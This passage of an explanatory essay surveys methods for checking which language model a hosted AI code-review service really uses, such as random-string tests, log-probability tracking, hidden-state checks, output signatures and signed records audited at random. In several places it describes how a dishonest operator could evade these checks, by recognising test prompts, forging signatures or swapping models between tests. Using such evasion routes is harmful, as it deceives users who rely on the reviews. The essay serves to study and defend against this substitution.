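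Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, also estimate how much of the traffic a provider has diverted. Their method, IRIS, asks for random digits or strings, because each model has its own habits when it tries to be random. Suppose 2% of the real model's strings look untypical of it, as do 52% of the substitute's and 17% of the service's. The diverted share is then:

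(0.17 − 0.02) / (0.52 − 0.02) = 0.30

Before contacting the suspect service, IRIS also uses a small trial to calculate how many requests it will need. For pairs of models that it could tell apart well enough, it detected a 30% diversion 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests. But it also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, which the paper attributes to compression and software differences. A flag is therefore weak evidence of fraud. A request for random digits also looks nothing like a request for a code review, so a dishonest provider could learn to recognise it.

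### Probabilities and internal signals

Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible tokens. These log probabilities reveal much more than the text does. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token at a time and watch for changes in its average log probability. Their method detected a change as small as one step of additional training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But a provider can stop returning log probabilities. Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service didn't return any in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues.

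In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) manage without them by looking for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next one. A small change to the model can switch which token is more likely, and this shows in the text. Both methods compare a service with its own past, so Asha could use them on a secret model. She would learn that something had changed, but not which model was running before or after.

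*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) requires more evidence from the provider. It is designed for platforms where people rent out spare computers to run open-weight models. Along with its answer, the provider returns a short list of numbers calculated from the model's hidden states, the internal values it computes while processing text. The platform has trained a small network to turn these numbers into a label that depends on the prompt and on a secret that only the user and the platform know. The user works out the correct label separately, and the two labels should match only if the numbers came from the right model.

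A single check takes under a hundredth of a second, wrongly rejects an honest provider less than 5% of the time, and accepts a smaller model less than 3% of the time. If the provider uses the same model throughout, 30 checks reduce the chance of either error to below one in 100,000. Occasional substitution is harder to detect. If an honest provider fails 5% of checks, one that substitutes the smaller model on a tenth of requests fails about 14%, and telling these rates apart takes more than 30 checks.

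A provider that collects several hundred examples made with one secret can learn to fake the numbers, so the platform has to keep changing the secret. The method has another weakness for code review, because the paper defines the hidden states as coming from the prompt and not the answer. A provider could run the right model on Leif's patch, return the correct numbers, and use a cheaper model to write the review.

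### A signature in the model's own output

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, 2025) found that almost every modern language model leaves a mark in its output without anybody adding it. Near the end of its calculation, the model scales its internal values to a fixed length, which places them on a sphere with thousands of dimensions. The last layer then stretches, rotates and shifts that sphere into an ellipse. Each model has its own ellipse, and each time the model produces a token, the log probabilities correspond to a point on that ellipse.

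To check an output, the verifier reverses the last layer's calculation and tests whether the point lands on the sphere. This requires only one token's log probabilities. In tests on four open-weight models, the right model's ellipse was always the closest by several orders of magnitude. The method could also distinguish a finished model from a version saved just before the end of its training.

A forger without the weights would have to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. For a typical 70-billion-parameter model, that would take about 34 million outputs, which would cost over $16 million at the prices the paper assumes. A rough extrapolation puts the computing time at thousands of years.

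These figures don't make the ellipse equivalent to a digital signature:

- Anyone who can check the ellipse knows enough to forge it. The paper compares it to a message authentication code, in which both sides share one secret key. Nadia could check a review this way, but couldn't prove to anyone else that she hadn't made the output herself.
- The ellipse of an open-weight model is public, so anyone can forge it.
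- The check covers one token at a time. A forger can save genuine outputs and put them together in a new order, so that "not", "safe" and "to merge" become a different verdict.
- The verifier needs log probabilities, and a review that arrives by email or as a comment on GitHub contains only text.

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) uses the order in which a model ranks possible tokens as a signature, and proves that forging it is computationally hard under the paper's own definition of forgery. Despite the title, the paper leaves open whether someone could fake an individual output, for both this signature and the ellipse signature. Any change to the weights completely changes the ranking signature, so it could identify an exact version of a model but not show that two versions are related.

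### What Asha could test

Suppose Asha wants to check a separate installation of Sashiko that is said to use Gemini 3.1 Pro. She can't use API-TAIL or SVIP because she doesn't have Gemini's weights. But Sashiko's program and prompts are public, so she could buy access to Gemini from Google, run her own copy of Sashiko, and use its reviews as the trusted set. This would be less convincing for the main service, which Google runs, because the reference would come from the company she is checking.

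A test like Gao and colleagues' needs about 250 answers from each side. If each answer is a patch review, that takes 875 million tokens a side at Sashiko's average of 3.5 million tokens per patch. Asha could avoid most of this token use by putting short questions directly to the model, if the operator allows it, but the operator could answer those questions with one model and write the reviews with another.

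Asha could also use reviews she has already received, which the operator can't recognise as a test. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that users of hosted services usually have to work this way, because they can't control the full prompt or the settings. API-TAIL needs only one reply per prompt, so she could try it on past reviews if the reviewer used an open-weight model and she knew everything it had read. At 40 patches a week, she would need five weeks to collect 200. Mei and colleagues tested only single replies of at most 400 tokens, so nobody knows how well the method would work on a review that combines many calls to a model.

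Even a perfect detector can miss a cheaper model if it checks too few reviews. If the cheaper model writes 10% of all reviews, the chance that a random sample of ten includes none of its work is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Asha needs to sample 29 reviews to bring that chance below 5%.

Several ordinary changes can also mislead her:

| What the operator does | What the test may show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the same model | A different model | Mei and colleagues flagged a service that adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones |
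| Compresses the model | No difference, or a different model | Cai and colleagues' text classifiers did no better than guessing, while Gao and colleagues' test often noticed |
| Changes how it discourages repetition | A different model | Until Mei and colleagues allowed for this setting, their test flagged the developer's own service in 27% of audits with short replies |
| Cuts the amount of reasoning | The right model, though its reviews are worse | Probably what happened to the resold Gemini 2.5 Flash |

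Asha can reduce these errors if the operator publishes its instructions and settings, since she can then use the same ones for her trusted set. She could also test the reviewer on known bugs, as Gushchin did with Sashiko. This would measure the quality she cares about, regardless of which model is running.

### Monday's test and Tuesday's review

Suppose Asha tests the reviewer on Monday and it passes. That night, the operator switches to a cheaper model, and on Tuesday the reviewer approves Leif's patch. Monday's result was correct, but it is evidence about which model wrote Tuesday's review only if Asha has some reason to believe that nothing changed overnight. Otsuka and colleagues similarly note that an agent's configuration can change between the check and the action. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang and colleagues advise researchers who use resellers to repeat a few test questions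 every day or every few thousand requests.

A pass also leaves some doubt about Monday itself. Suppose Asha thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance that the operator was using the previous release for a tenth of its reviews. If her test would catch this 69% of the time and almost never raises a false alarm, a pass reduces her estimate to:

(0.20 × 0.31) / (0.20 × 0.31 + 0.80) = 7%

A second independent pass would reduce it to about 2%, provided the operator can't tell which requests are tests. Even if Asha proved that the operator was substituting an older model, she wouldn't know which reviews that model had written.

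A digital signature is exact and covers a single review, but it doesn't show which model wrote the review, because the operator can use the same key with any model. Asha's test provides evidence about the model, but only about a service over a period, and with a known rate of error.

### Combining a test with signatures

Signed records and outside tests can support each other. With every review, the operator would sign a record that names the commit, the model version, the instructions and the settings, and includes a hash of the review. An auditor would later pick some of these records at random and run the named model again on the same input. The operator has to sign before knowing which reviews the auditor will pick, so it can't use the named model only for the reviews that will be tested. The auditor also no longer has to rely on Monday's test to judge Tuesday's review, because reviews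 from both days can be picked.

The auditor can learn more from each review if the record also contains the sampling seed, the number from which the program derives its random choices. The auditor can then predict almost exactly what the named model should have written, but has to allow for some mismatches because of small differences between machines. *DiFR* distinguishes these shared-seed checks from tests that compare an output with a model's whole distribution.

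If the operator used another model for 10% of its reviews and the auditor could recognise each substitution, checking 30 reviews at random would expose at least one about 96% of the time. The signature would then prevent the operator from denying that it had named the wrong model. The auditor could also sign and date the test results for the reviewer's version history.

The reviews that the auditor didn't pick would remain unverified, and the audit could easily miss a rare substitution. If the operator cheated on one review in 1,000, a sample of 30 would miss the substitution 97% of the time. An attacker who needs only one bad patch approved could accept those odds. For important patches, the project could have the auditor rerun the review before merging. Anyone with enough computing power can do this with an open-weight model, but if the model is secret, the auditor needs the developer's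 cooperation or has to rely on the developer's own service for the answer.
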